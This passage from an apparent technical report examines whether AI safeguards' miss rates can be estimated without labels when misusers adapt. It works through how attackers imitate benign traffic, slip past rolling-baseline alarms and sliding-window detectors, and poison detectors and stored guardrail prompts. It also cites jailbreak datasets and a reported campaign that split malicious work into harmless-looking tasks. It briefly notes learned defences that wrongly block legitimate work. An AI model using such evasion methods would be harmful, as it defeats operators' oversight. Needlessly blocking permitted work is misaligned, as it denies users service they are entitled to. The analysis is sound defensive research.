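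Their experiments show a version of this effect in models trained with methods that make source and target look alike. The tighter form of the bound, which uses only the network's outputs, held in 75% of cases for these models, compared with 99% for models trained in other ways. Where it failed for these models, it was too low by about 5 points on average. The form that uses all the network's internal features held every time in both groups, but it was off by an average of 19 points for these models and 28 points for the others. A stronger critic therefore makes the assumption more likely to hold but loosens the bound.

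### Do secrecy, randomness or more estimators help?

Keeping a classifier secret is a common defence, which Hardt and colleagues consider fragile because details leak and outsiders can often work out the rules from the decisions. Biggio and colleagues recommend that designers assume the adversary may learn how the system works. They claim only that this delays each step of the arms race by making attackers spend more time and effort.

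An estimator is easier to keep secret than a safeguard because it gives attackers less feedback. An attacker can send a safeguard 500 requests in a day and get 500 answers, but learns about the estimator only when the operator acts on it, perhaps by tightening the rules after a bad weekly figure. At one visible reaction a week, 500 observations would take almost ten years. Secrecy could therefore delay a deliberate attack on the estimator for a long time, provided nobody leaks or publishes the method. It doesn't protect against attacks on the model that mislead the estimator by accident, as in the intent and label-shift examples.

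*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) analyses classifiers that accept inputs with published probabilities, so their value doesn't depend on secrecy. Whether randomness helps a safeguard depends on the penalty for a failed attempt. If the safeguard flags a disguised request half the time and the sender can retry without penalty, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 97%. If the sender loses an account worth 15 with each flag and gains 10 from a success, a single attempt has an expected value of $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 15 = -2.5$, so a rational attacker doesn't make it.

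An operator can also pick at random which features the estimator uses each week. An attacker who wants to stay hidden then has to disguise all of them. This raises the cost of an attack on the estimator, but it can't rescue an assumption that is false for every choice of features. (Picking requests at random and *labelling* them is different, because the labels add information that the traffic lacks.)

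Running several estimators helps only when they rely on different evidence. Average confidence and average thresholded confidence both rely on the model's confidence scores. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the costs of changing separate features add up. Suppose success is worth 10 to the adversary, and disguising the wording costs 2, the timing 4 and the account history 5. If three estimators each use a different one of these features, misleading all three costs 11, which is more than success is worth. Running more estimators also produces more false alarms. If ten independent monitors each raise a false alarm in 5% of ordinary weeks, at least one of them will do so in about 40% of those weeks.

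All of this depends on costs that the operator can only guess. Hardt and colleagues found that, on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, a classifier built around a rough guess at spammers' costs beat a standard one, even when the guess was substantially wrong and there was only a little gaming. But they tested a classifier, and estimates of a miss rate may be more sensitive to a wrong guess.

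The table gives a verdict on each assumption when it is used to estimate a safeguard's miss rate.

| Assumption | What the adversary can change | What it costs them | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The purpose behind a wording, or the wording itself | Nothing for purpose, often little for wording | Fails for misuse. Can hold where the input settles the label and the source covers it |
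| Label shift | What misuse looks like | The cheapest disguise that passes | Fails for the miss rate. The benign half mostly holds, so the false-flag rate is still usable |
| Sparse joint shift | Any feature that is cheap to change | The sum of the costs of those features | Holds only if most features are costly to fake and still separate the classes |
| Stable confidence | How confident the model is when it errs | Sometimes nothing beyond the attack on the model | Fails |
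| Models make different mistakes | Whether a disguise works on both models | More if the second model gives no feedback | Survives in part. High disagreement is a warning, but low disagreement is not reassurance |
| Linear trends across domains | The type of shift | Little, especially when misuse is rare | Fails |
| A strong enough critic | How closely misuse resembles source traffic | The cost of imitating every feature the critic uses | Survives if the critic can separate the disguised requests, but the bound is too loose for rare misuse |

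## Can imitation of benign traffic be seen without labels?

People who misuse a service can make their requests resemble benign ones in the features that a monitor observes. If the match is perfect, no amount of unlabelled traffic can reveal the misuse. Most imitation is probably imperfect, and detection then depends on whether the remaining difference stands out from the ordinary variation in benign traffic.

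### The limit on any test

*Total variation distance* measures how different two distributions are. Take every event that an operator could check, such as "the request is long" or "the account is new and the request arrived at night", and compare how often it happens among benign requests and among misuse. The largest gap is the total variation distance. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. With $B$ for the distribution of benign requests and $M$ for misuse, *Lecture Note on LCSSX's Lower Bounds for Non-Adaptive Distribution-free Property Testing* (2020) gives two equivalent formulas:

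$$\text{TV}(B, M) = \max_E \big|B(E) - M(E)\big| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \big|B(x) - M(x)\big|.$$

In the earlier example of long and short requests, 90% of the misuse and 30% of the benign requests were long, so the distance was 0.6. No rule based on length can produce a larger gap than 60 points between its catch rate and its false-flag rate. When misusers shortened their requests to match benign ones, the distance fell to 0, so any rule based on length would flag the same share of both. In general,

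$$\text{catch rate} \;\le\; \text{false-flag rate} + \text{TV}(B, M)$$

for every rule that uses only the observed features, however complicated the rule is.

The same inequality limits tests on a whole body of traffic. Suppose an operator tests $n$ requests to find out whether ordinary traffic $P$ has changed to $Q$, and accepts a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$. The *power* of the test is the probability that it raises an alarm when the change has happened. Then

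$$\text{power} \;\le\; \alpha + \text{TV}(P^n, Q^n) \;\le\; \alpha + \sqrt{\tfrac{n}{2}\,\text{KL}(P, Q)}.$$

Here $P^n$ is the distribution of $n$ independent requests, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is another measure of difference that is 0 when the distributions are identical. The second inequality comes from *Statistical Windows in Testing for the Initial Distribution* (2018). If all the earlier traffic was benign and the imitation is perfect, $Q$ equals $P$ and the last term is 0 for every $n$. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate then detects the misuse at most 5% of the time, however many requests the operator has.

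If people whom the safeguard used to catch start to imitate benign traffic perfectly, the traffic changes because their old requests disappear. But as in the label-shift examples, it looks as if they had left the service.

A distance above zero doesn't guarantee that a test will work, because the operator may not know what to look for. *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) gives a simple example, which can be restated for a safeguard. Suppose benign scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while misuse scores are spread evenly over either the lower half or the upper half. The distance is 0.5 in both cases. With one observation and a 5% false-alarm rate, a test can detect either kind of misuse at most 10% of the time, and a test that reaches 10% for one kind never detects the other. More observations would solve the problem in this example. They help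 less if attackers can choose among finer and finer patterns, because any fixed test on a fixed amount of traffic loses its power as the patterns get finer.

### Dilution by benign traffic

Misuse is rare, so even misuse that looks nothing like benign traffic changes the overall distribution only slightly. If it makes up a share $e$ of the new traffic and the rest keeps its old distribution $P$, then

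$$\text{TV}\big(P,\; (1-e)P + eM\big) = e \cdot \text{TV}(P, M) \;\le\; e.$$

For the 2,000 disguised requests in the running example, $e$ is 0.2%, so the probability of any event can change by at most 0.2 percentage points. The same limit applies to the share of requests below ATC's threshold, and to average confidence because it is a mean of numbers between 0 and 1.

The true overall error rate barely changes either. When weekly misses rise from 100 to 2,100 and false flags stay at about 1,000, the miss rate rises from 10% to 70%, but the overall error rate rises only from 0.11% to 0.31%. That change of 0.2 points is a quarter of ATC's estimation error on ImageNet photographs, its best result in the earlier comparison.

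A constant bias wouldn't matter to an operator who only compares one week with the next, because an estimate that is always three points too high can still rise by 0.2 points when the true error rate does. But detecting that rise would require the bias to stay constant to within about a tenth of a point while the traffic changes. It would also require the disguised requests to lower the model's confidence, which good imitations don't do.

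Misuse can still be detectable when it is heavily diluted by benign traffic. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (2012) shows that a test can reliably detect a vanishingly small share of unusual observations if enough of them have values that ordinary data almost never reach. Suppose the scores of benign requests follow a standard normal distribution. In a million of these requests, the operator should expect about 0.07 scores above 5.26. If 1,000 misuse requests arrive and a tenth of them score above that level, there will be about 100 such scores. The operator can find them by looking at the highest scores, whereas an average over all the traffic would hide them.

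Even rare misuse is easy to find if it differs from benign traffic in a way the detector measures. If it doesn't differ at all, it can be impossible to find even when it is common. An attacker who imitates benign traffic well is harder to detect because the misuse is both rare and similar to benign traffic.

### How much traffic a test needs

Suppose the operator knows from long experience that the safeguard flags 0.19% of traffic. Then 1,000 disguised requests a week, or 0.1% of the traffic, take the place of benign ones. The disguise isn't perfect, and the safeguard flags 5% of them. That adds 50 flags, minus the one false flag it would have raised on the benign requests they replaced, so the flag rate rises by $\delta = 49$ per million. To detect this with a two-sided test at 5% significance and 80% power, the operator needs about

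$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.0019 \times 0.9981}{0.000049^2} \approx 6.2 \text{ million requests},$$

where $p$ is the usual flag rate. This takes just over six weeks, during which about 5,900 disguised requests get through. After one week the chance of detection is only about 20%, because random variation alone typically moves the weekly number of flags by 44.

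The number of requests needed grows with the inverse square of $\delta$, so a slightly better disguise can delay detection for years:

| Share of disguised requests that the safeguard flags | Extra flags per million requests | Requests needed | Time at a million a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 199 | 0.4 million | 3 days |
| 5% | 49 | 6.2 million | 6 weeks |
| 1% | 9 | 180 million | 3.5 years |
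| 0.1%, as for benign requests | 0 | No number is enough | Never |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the flag rate on benign traffic never changes. If it rose from 0.1% to 0.105%, perhaps because of a school holiday or a news story, the safeguard would raise 50 more flags per million without any new misuse. Six weeks of data would establish that flags had become more common, but even with more data the operator couldn't tell why.

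### What imitation costs

The strength of these limits depends on which features the operator measures. Two kinds of request may match in length but differ in wording, or match in wording but come from accounts with very different histories. Adding a feature can increase the total variation distance between them but never reduce it. An attacker who matches every feature usually has to give up speed, scale or usefulness.

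Suppose that benign accounts send about 20 requests a week and that one request in 50 touches on a sensitive subject. Someone who wants to send 2,000 misuse requests a week at a normal pace needs 100 accounts. To match the normal mix of subjects as well, they have to send 49 harmless requests with each misuse request. That takes 100,000 requests a week from 5,000 accounts, each sending one misuse request every two and a half weeks. The extra accounts would increase the service's traffic by about 10%, which an operator would almost certainly notice.

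Weak differences also add up over an account's history. Suppose a phrase appears in 20% of misuse requests and 10% of benign ones, independently across requests. The distance between the distributions is 0.1 for a single request but 0.69 for a sequence of 50. Flagging accounts that use the phrase at least eight times in 50 requests would catch 81% of misusers' accounts and 12% of benign ones. The 12% false-flag rate is far too high for blocking accounts, but a change in the number of flagged accounts could be a useful signal.

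Testing one feature at a time misses changes in the correlations between features, as Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*. For example, attackers could match the usual shares of new accounts and technical questions, but send far more technical questions from new accounts than benign users do. Only a test of the two features together would detect this.

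Research on attacks against web servers provides some evidence that richer features help. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) edited 69 attacks of 20 types to match the common attributes of ordinary web requests, so that only the malicious content distinguished them. They scored detectors on how well they separated these attacks from ordinary requests at false-alarm rates up to 1%, with 1 as a perfect score. A detector that compared the frequencies of single bytes scored 0.913, and one that used runs of three bytes scored 0.987. But nobody had tuned the attacks to evade the three-byte detector, and a misuse request in plain English may contain nothing as distinctive as attack code.

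#### When the cost is small

Imitating benign traffic does not slow or limit someone who needs only one answer. They can open an account, ask one question and leave. The account has no history to compare, and many new benign users also ask only one question. The argument that imitation reduces an attacker's speed and scale is therefore strongest for people who need many requests, such as a group running a large fraud, and weakest where a single success does serious harm.

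Imitation also takes no effort if misuse requests already look benign, like the burglar's question about locks. Account history might distinguish burglars from locksmiths, but only if burglars' other requests are unusual. An attacker can also buy a stolen account that has an established history.

Operators can't always use richer features either. Privacy rules may prevent them from storing conversations or linking requests to a person, and an attacker who spreads a task across several companies shows each one only part of it.

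An operator who finds a difference still doesn't know the safeguard's error rate. A thousand new accounts that all send requests at the same pace might be a coordinated attack or a class of students following a worksheet. Someone has to read some of the requests to find out which it is and whether the safeguard missed any misuse.

### Monitors that learn from the traffic they measure

Because benign traffic drifts, many monitors keep updating their baseline for normal traffic. This reduces false alarms, but it also lets attackers change the baseline against which their own traffic is compared.

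The simplest example is a rolling baseline. Suppose an alarm sounds when flags exceed the average of the previous four weeks by 10%. If flags grow by 3% every week, they stay about 8% above that average, so the alarm never sounds, even though flags more than quadruple in a year. A fixed baseline would catch the growth within four weeks, but would also set off the alarm whenever the service gained ordinary users.

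Hinder and colleagues worked out exactly which changes a detector misses when it compares the average distributions of two periods. If the periods are adjacent sliding windows of equal length, it misses only patterns that repeat at intervals of that length. An operator who compares each week with the one before would therefore miss misuse that peaks every Saturday. Comparing each week with a fixed reference period would reveal this misuse if it changes the weekly average. Combining detectors with different windows helps because a change stays hidden only if every detector misses it.

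This insensitivity can be useful. When Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, a detector with one-day windows flagged weekends, while one with one-week windows ignored the weekly cycle and mainly detected the leak. An operator who chooses a weekly window to avoid false alarms at weekends may also miss attackers, who, unlike leaks, can learn to follow the cycle.

#### Gradual poisoning

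Poisoning means corrupting the data a system learns from. Kloft and Laskov analysed how it affects a simple anomaly detector. The detector represents requests as points, keeps a running average of them and flags any point more than a set distance from the average. Anyone who can send requests can gradually pull the average towards an attack until the detector accepts the attack as normal.

How much effort this takes depends on the detector's memory. To shift the average by $D$ radii, an attacker who controls all the new data needs about

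$$n\,(e^{D} - 1) \text{ points if the detector keeps all past data}, \qquad nD \text{ points if it keeps only a window of } n.$$

With $n = 1{,}000$, a shift of three radii takes about 19,000 points if the detector keeps everything, compared with 3,000 if it doesn't. Keeping everything is therefore much safer against large shifts, although it makes the detector slow to follow real changes. But the 20 types of attack in Kloft and Laskov's tests needed shifts of only 0.06 to 0.18 radii. A shift of 0.18 radii takes 197 points with the longer memory and 180 without it, so the longer memory adds almost no protection.

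Limiting the attacker's share of traffic protects the detector much better. If attackers control a share $\nu$ of the new data, the expected shift never exceeds $\nu/(1-\nu)$, however long they continue. The 20 types of attack needed between 5.5% and 15% of all traffic to succeed. For one, the predicted minimum was 15.2%, and in a simulation the attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. Kloft and Laskov argue that producing this much traffic on a busy site would usually cost more than the attack is worth. They also recommend that operators stop updating the detector when false alarms rise above a set level, which requires measuring false alarms reliably.

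In the running example, 5.5% would be 55,000 requests a week, far more than the 2,000 disguised ones. But the guarantee covers only this simple detector and assumes that the average of benign traffic does not change.

#### Models that label their own data

Attackers need to manipulate much less data when a model uses *semi-supervised learning*. Such a model trains on a few labelled examples, guesses labels for many unlabelled ones, and then trains on those guesses. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that manipulating 0.1% of the unlabelled images could make a model assign a chosen image to any class the attacker wanted. Comparable attacks on labelled training data had needed 1%. The more accurate methods were also more vulnerable, so better training is unlikely to solve the problem.

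In a million requests, 0.1% is 1,000, the amount of misuse in an ordinary week of the running example. Human review of the unlabelled data would help, but Carlini notes that it would remove the reason for using unlabelled data. He describes his own two defences, which find and remove poisoned examples, as only partial remedies.

Self-training ensembles also learn from guessed labels, so they may share this weakness, but Carlini's experiments don't show that they do. He studied image classifiers and attacked individual images, while an attack on an estimator would have to change an error rate over all the traffic. No one appears to have published an attempt at such an attack.

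#### Models that adapt as they run

*Test-time adaptation* goes further and updates a model on unlabelled inputs while it is in use, usually one batch at a time. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) reports that an attacker who supplied 5% of a batch could cause errors of their choosing on other people's inputs in that batch. The attack succeeded over 92% of the time on artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs. An attacker with a tiny share of the week's traffic might still make up 5% of a single batch.

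Later work made the setting more realistic and looked for defences. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) has an attacker and benign users query the same model as it adapts, and counts the errors on the benign users' inputs. *MedBN* (2024) found that an earlier defence was of limited use and proposed a more robust way to compute the batch statistics that adaptation relies on. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) compares its defence with MedBN and includes a test in which every input in the stream is malicious.

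*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) notes that an adapting model has no access to true labels during deployment. An operator who checks for poisoning with a label-free estimator has to make sure the estimator doesn't learn from the same poisoned stream, as self-training ensembles would.

#### Safeguards that update themselves

The same problem affects safeguards on language models. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and flag harmful prompts. A threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts can miss that rate after developers update the language model, and in one case it flagged 15%. Resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts corrected the false-flag rate without new labels. The classifiers then caught 35% to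 72% of harmful prompts, depending on the language model and dataset.

An operator without a stored set could use live traffic, choosing the new threshold so that it flags the same share of traffic as before. This works if the share of misuse hasn't changed. But when harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic, the classifiers caught only 21% to 32% of them, and at 25% they caught 4% to 7%. Keeping the flagged share constant raises the threshold as misuse becomes more common. This happens even without poisoning, and the number of flags still looks normal.

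Stored prompts are safe only if attackers can't add to them. A 1% threshold on 1,000 prompts depends on the ten highest scores, so a few bad entries can ruin it. After Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the stored set with harmful prompts, the classifiers caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

An operator with a clean set can also check whether the false-flag rate has changed. Shire and Kim's estimate, which uses the mean and spread of the scores on stored benign prompts, detected 92% of the damaging changes and correctly cleared 90% of the harmless ones. ATC, adapted to the same task, detected 48%. But checks on benign prompts can't measure the miss rate. In another experiment, an attacker controlled the model update. In three of five attempts, the attacker reduced detection of one category of harm without triggering this check or another that needed no new labels. A check on labelled harmful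 prompts did detect the loss, but no attacker had tried to evade that check.

Other safeguards learn from attacks they encounter. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety rules. In *Rapid Poison*, they found that corrupting 1% of the data used to retrain these classifiers could greatly increase both missed jailbreaks and false flags. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a rule that an agent's defence learns from a real attack can block that attack but also keep the agent from doing legitimate work.

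*Membrane* (2026) presents a safeguard that stores lessons from past attacks and looks them up when a similar request arrives. With 20% of the new lessons poisoned, the success rate of attacks rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, while refusals of benign requests rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. The safeguard retrieved poisoned lessons for at most 7.5% of requests, and a separate filter removed at least a third of those it retrieved. The developers tested their own system, and the rise in false refusals is substantial, but the results show that a system can learn from traffic without giving each new example much influence.

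*Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Mohus and Li, 2023) reviews 86 papers on attacks against unsupervised learning. It found poisoning attacks against most types of method, but few defences other than those that protect privacy.

Imitating benign traffic can defeat a learning safeguard without any poisoning. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a safeguard that updates itself when it receives unfamiliar requests. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) points out that harmful requests that look like ordinary traffic may never trigger such an update. The system it proposes looks for failures in production traffic and has people confirm a small number of them, so it still relies on some labels.

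## How adaptive is real misuse?

Label-free estimators might still work on misuse traffic if most misusers never adapt. Finding a way past a safeguard takes time and some skill, so many people who want a harmful answer will copy a prompt someone else has posted. Misuse then changes mainly as different prompts become popular. People who copy prompts pay little attention to the safeguard's mistakes and none to the operator's estimates, so their requests may undergo a natural shift, much as a clinic's patient population gets older.

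The best evidence for this view comes from *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which combines 3,900 dated jailbreaks with 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. It studies general-purpose jailbreaks, templates that a user can combine with any harmful request.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues trained a detector on human-labeled prompts from the first month and then left it unchanged. At a false-flag rate of 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

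The researchers also retrained the detector each week on its own labels for the new prompts, treating those labels as correct. Over the whole period, this cut the miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on human labels for every prompt did no better.

The table gives miss rates for this experiment and for harder versions with only one week of labelled data at the start.

| Labelled data at the start | False-flag rate | Retraining | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on human labels |
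|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.1% | Weekly | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| One week | 0.3% | Weekly | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | 0.3% | Monthly | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| One week | 1% | Weekly | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week | 1% | Every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |

With one week of labels, self-training helped much less, and at a false-flag rate of 1% it did slightly worse than no retraining. The researchers repeated only the first experiment. Its results for the unchanged detector varied by about two points between runs, so the small differences in the other rows may be noise. But the gap between the detector's own labels and human labels is consistent. Self-training works if the detector starts out good and attacks change slowly enough for it to label the new ones correctly.

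Malware research has a similar result. *LFreeDA* (2025) adapts Windows malware detectors using labels it generates itself, and it matched methods that needed up to 300 human-labelled examples of the new malware. It still needs many unlabelled files of each class.

In Piet and colleagues' results, the unchanged detector's confidence on the hardest jailbreaks fell gradually as the detector got worse. Confidence falls the same way on many natural shifts, so this result is encouraging for confidence-based estimators.

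However, nobody appears to have run a label-free estimator on this dataset, and the decline would be hard for one to measure. Jailbreaks make up about 17% of the prompts, so a 5.3-point rise in the miss rate adds only 0.9 points to the overall error rate, about the size of ATC's smallest error on a natural shift. In the running example, where misuse is 0.1% of traffic, the same rise would increase weekly misses from 2 to 55 and the overall error rate by about 0.005 points. An estimator of the miss rate itself would have to detect those 55 misses among about 998,000 unflagged benign requests. So even if misuse drifts as slowly as this, an operator probably couldn't measure the decline without labels.

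### Why real attackers may change faster

Some of the slowness comes from how Piet and colleagues built the dataset. About 900 of the jailbreaks are prompts that people posted on forums and similar sites. The other 3,000 are simulated uses of just 76 templates from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates at random. About half the time, they favoured templates with the most votes, to represent novices. The rest of the time, they favoured those gaining votes fastest, to represent experienced users.

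Each template therefore appears about 40 times on average, with a different harmful request each time. A detector that retrains weekly will often have seen a template before. This repetition may be realistic, since people do reuse popular prompts. But the simulation assumes it, so the results aren't independent evidence that misuse changes slowly.

The researchers also left out jailbreaks that take several turns and those written for a single harmful request. They note that both kinds may drift differently.

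A bigger limitation is that nobody in the dataset was trying to get past the detector. Piet and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't design jailbreaks to evade it. This holds automatically here, because people wrote the jailbreaks in 2023 to get past chatbots, before the researchers built the detector. The change in jailbreaks was therefore a natural shift for the detector, even though every jailbreak was an attack on a chatbot. The dataset may well reflect how people responded when developers made chatbots harder to jailbreak, but it can't show what they would do if this detector started blocking their prompts.

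Piet and colleagues also assume covariate shift, which means a given text is as likely to be misuse in December as in February. This assumption is reasonable for general-purpose jailbreaks, since a text that tells a chatbot to ignore its safety rules rarely has an innocent purpose. It is much less reasonable for requests like the question about locks.

Self-training would also be riskier on traffic where misuse is rarer. In this dataset, the detector has a miss rate of 0.3% and a false-flag rate of 0.1%, and over 99% of the prompts it labels as jailbreaks are jailbreaks. In the running example, the same detector would flag 997 misuse requests and 999 benign ones each week. About half of its misuse labels would be wrong, and it would train on those mistakes even if no one tried to poison it.

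#### Judging a prompt by what it does

Self-training fails on attacks that look nothing like earlier ones. Piet and colleagues tested this with jailbreaks from two automated methods that don't appear in the dataset. Among the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, the self-trained detector caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

A second monitor, built for such attacks, needs no training on labelled jailbreaks and can detect ones that look completely unfamiliar. It first checks whether the chatbot's answer was harmful. If so, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it accompanied, and the monitor tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each about a different type of harm. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the monitor counts the prompt as a jailbreak.

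The monitor caught 51% and 79% of the successful jailbreaks from the two automated methods. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers and 81.5% of all attempts, with a false-flag rate of 1%. The self-trained detector did better, but the two make different mistakes. Of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed, 57% produced harmful answers, and the monitor caught three-quarters of those.

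This is some of the best evidence that a second model can reveal errors the first one misses, as disagreement methods require. Rewording a jailbreak doesn't help an attacker much if the monitor looks at what the chatbot does in response.

The monitor still has to recognise a harmful answer. An answer about locks would probably look harmless, so the monitor would stop there. In the running example, a false-flag rate of 1% would also mean about 10,000 false alarms a week, alongside fewer than 1,000 true ones. Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to find new attacks for analysts to examine, which seems more realistic than using it to count misses.

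### What malware shows about slow and fast drift

Malware detectors have faced adversaries for longer, and labels usually arrive eventually, so researchers can go back and check how well a detector performed. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) did this for Android malware classifiers, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. It measured performance with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect classifier.

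Two well-known malware classifiers scored 0.91 and 0.83 when the training and test sets both mixed apps from 2014 to 2016. When the classifiers were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Mixing the years lets a classifier train on malware closely related to the malware in the test set, but no operator can train a classifier on future attacks.

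Scores also depended heavily on the share of malware in the test set. One classifier, trained mostly on malware, scored 0.96 on later apps when 90% of them were malware and 0.30 when only 10% were. A detector's score on a jailbreak benchmark may likewise be much higher than its score on traffic where misuse is rare.

Retraining on human labels doesn't necessarily stop the decline. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) followed ten Android malware classifiers over 30 months to December 2024. Each month, they retrained every classifier on the correct labels for 400 apps, chosen mainly because the classifier was uncertain about them. All ten still got worse, typically losing 0.8 to 1.6 F1 points (out of 100) a month. But on three older datasets, the performance of some of the same methods mostly held steady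 or improved. Malware can drift quickly or slowly, so ten months of jailbreaks are a weak guide to how misuse will drift in general.

It's also unclear how much of this drift comes from attackers. Herzog and colleagues list adversarial adaptation as one cause, along with changes in benign software and features that don't last, but they treat all of the drift as natural shift.

#### Does confidence still track errors?

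There appear to be no published tests of ATC or the other confidence-based estimators on malware. Herzog and colleagues provide indirect evidence by testing whether low confidence still indicated errors. For each classifier, they looked at the 400 apps it was least confident about each month, which were about 12% of new apps on average. If confidence were unrelated to errors, these apps would contain about 12% of the errors. They contained 17% to 31%, so most errors were among apps the classifier was more confident about.

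Most of the confidence scores also got worse over time at separating errors from correct predictions. One score was slightly better than chance at this in the first six months and slightly worse than chance in the last six. On one of the older datasets, a classifier's F1 rose while its confidence ranking went from useful to worse than random.

ATC can still be right when the ranking is poor, because the mistakes on either side of its threshold can cancel out. But if errors keep changing position in the ranking, there is little reason to expect those mistakes to keep cancelling out.

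Most of Herzog and colleagues' measures require labels. The main exception is the share of apps that exceed an uncertainty threshold and go to an analyst. For one classifier, the researchers compared two confidence scores on the same predictions, so the errors were identical. Yet 24% of apps went to analysts under one score and 13% under the other. An operator who used this share to judge how often the classifier was wrong would have reached very different conclusions depending on the score.

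Simple alarms have a better record. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) presents a method that counts the inputs in a classifier's region of uncertainty and raises an alarm when the number changes. On ten datasets, including four from cybersecurity, the method performed about as well as a drift detector with access to all the labels. ATC also counts uncertain inputs, but it has to estimate how much performance has changed, which is harder than detecting that it may have changed.

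#### Estimating misses from several detectors

One label-free method comes from malware research. In *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2018) estimate the miss rates of many antivirus detectors from their votes on the same files. They first treat the majority vote as the truth, then correct for the majority's possible mistakes. The method assumes that the detectors decide independently and that each detector is equally likely to miss any malicious file.

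Evasive malware breaks both assumptions. Suppose 100 files are malicious and 20 of them evade every detector, while each detector independently misses 10% of the other 80. With enough detectors, the majority vote labels the 80 malicious and the 20 benign. Each detector then appears to miss 8 files out of 80, or 10%, but it really misses 28 out of 100. The correction relies on the same two assumptions, so it can't recover the missing 20.

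Du and colleagues acknowledge that some detectors may be better at catching certain types of malware, and that the equal-chance assumption needs more study. They validated the method on synthetic data with known labels, then applied it to real files from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. They had no true labels to check the results on the real files.

#### Late labels have errors too

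Checking an estimate against late labels is only as reliable as the labels themselves. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) reports that antivirus products took about 19 days to detect most threats in two collections of malware, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that the products' verdicts take about a year to settle. Training a detector on settled labels before they would have been available can exaggerate its performance. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) found that a detector appeared to catch 91% of malware, at a false-flag rate of 0.5%, when its training data included such labels, but caught 72% when it used only the labels available at the time.

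Poor labels can also make a good detector look bad. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) tested a detector of abuse against AI services in a setting where the true labels were known. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the detector scored 0.99 out of 1 against the true labels, but 0.31 against the late, noisy and incomplete labels that an operator would usually have.

Malware labels often come from antivirus products. Herzog and colleagues count an app as malware if at least two products flag it, and Pendlebury and colleagues count it as benign if none do. An app that fooled every product would count as benign in both studies, even years later. The measured decline could be too small if the best-disguised malware is becoming more common.

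Fraud has an independent source of labels, because customers complain about charges they didn't make. Until those complaints arrive, though, monitoring has to work without labels, as it does elsewhere. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested label-free monitoring by adding artificial changes to a public dataset of about 590,000 transactions. The monitoring detected every change that affected the inputs and missed those that altered only which transactions were fraudulent. Those misses were inevitable because the inputs were unchanged. The experiment doesn't show how often real fraudsters change tactics without affecting the inputs.

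The evidence on spam is thinner. Biggio and colleagues simulated the spammers who defeated all eight of their filters, so their test shows what a well-informed spammer could do, but not how quickly real spammers change. For misuse of AI systems, labels may never arrive, even late. Someone who gets a harmful answer from a chatbot has no reason to report it, and a victim may not know that a chatbot was involved.

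### What developers' misuse reports can show

AI developers sometimes publish accounts of misuse they have caught. In November 2025, Anthropic reported on an espionage campaign that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Its operators claimed to work for a cybersecurity firm that was testing defences, and they divided the work into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own.

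The operators in this case imitated benign users. Real security testers make many of the same requests, so a monitor that looks for obviously harmful answers could miss the campaign. The case shows that some misusers do much more than copy a popular prompt. It is weaker evidence that they adapt over time, because the operators may have planned the cover story before they encountered any safeguards.

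Reports like this can't show how common such behaviour is, because they include only the misuse that a developer caught. Suppose 900 misusers copy known prompts and 100 adapt to the safeguard. If the developer catches half of the first group and 5% of the second, it will find 450 people who copy and 5 who adapt. Adaptive misusers would then be about 1% of those caught but 10% of all misusers.

Publication can create the opposite bias, because a developer is more likely to write about a state-sponsored campaign than about hundreds of people who pasted in an old jailbreak. Readers of the reports might therefore overestimate how sophisticated misusers usually are. Correcting for either bias requires knowing both the catch rates and how the developer chose its cases.

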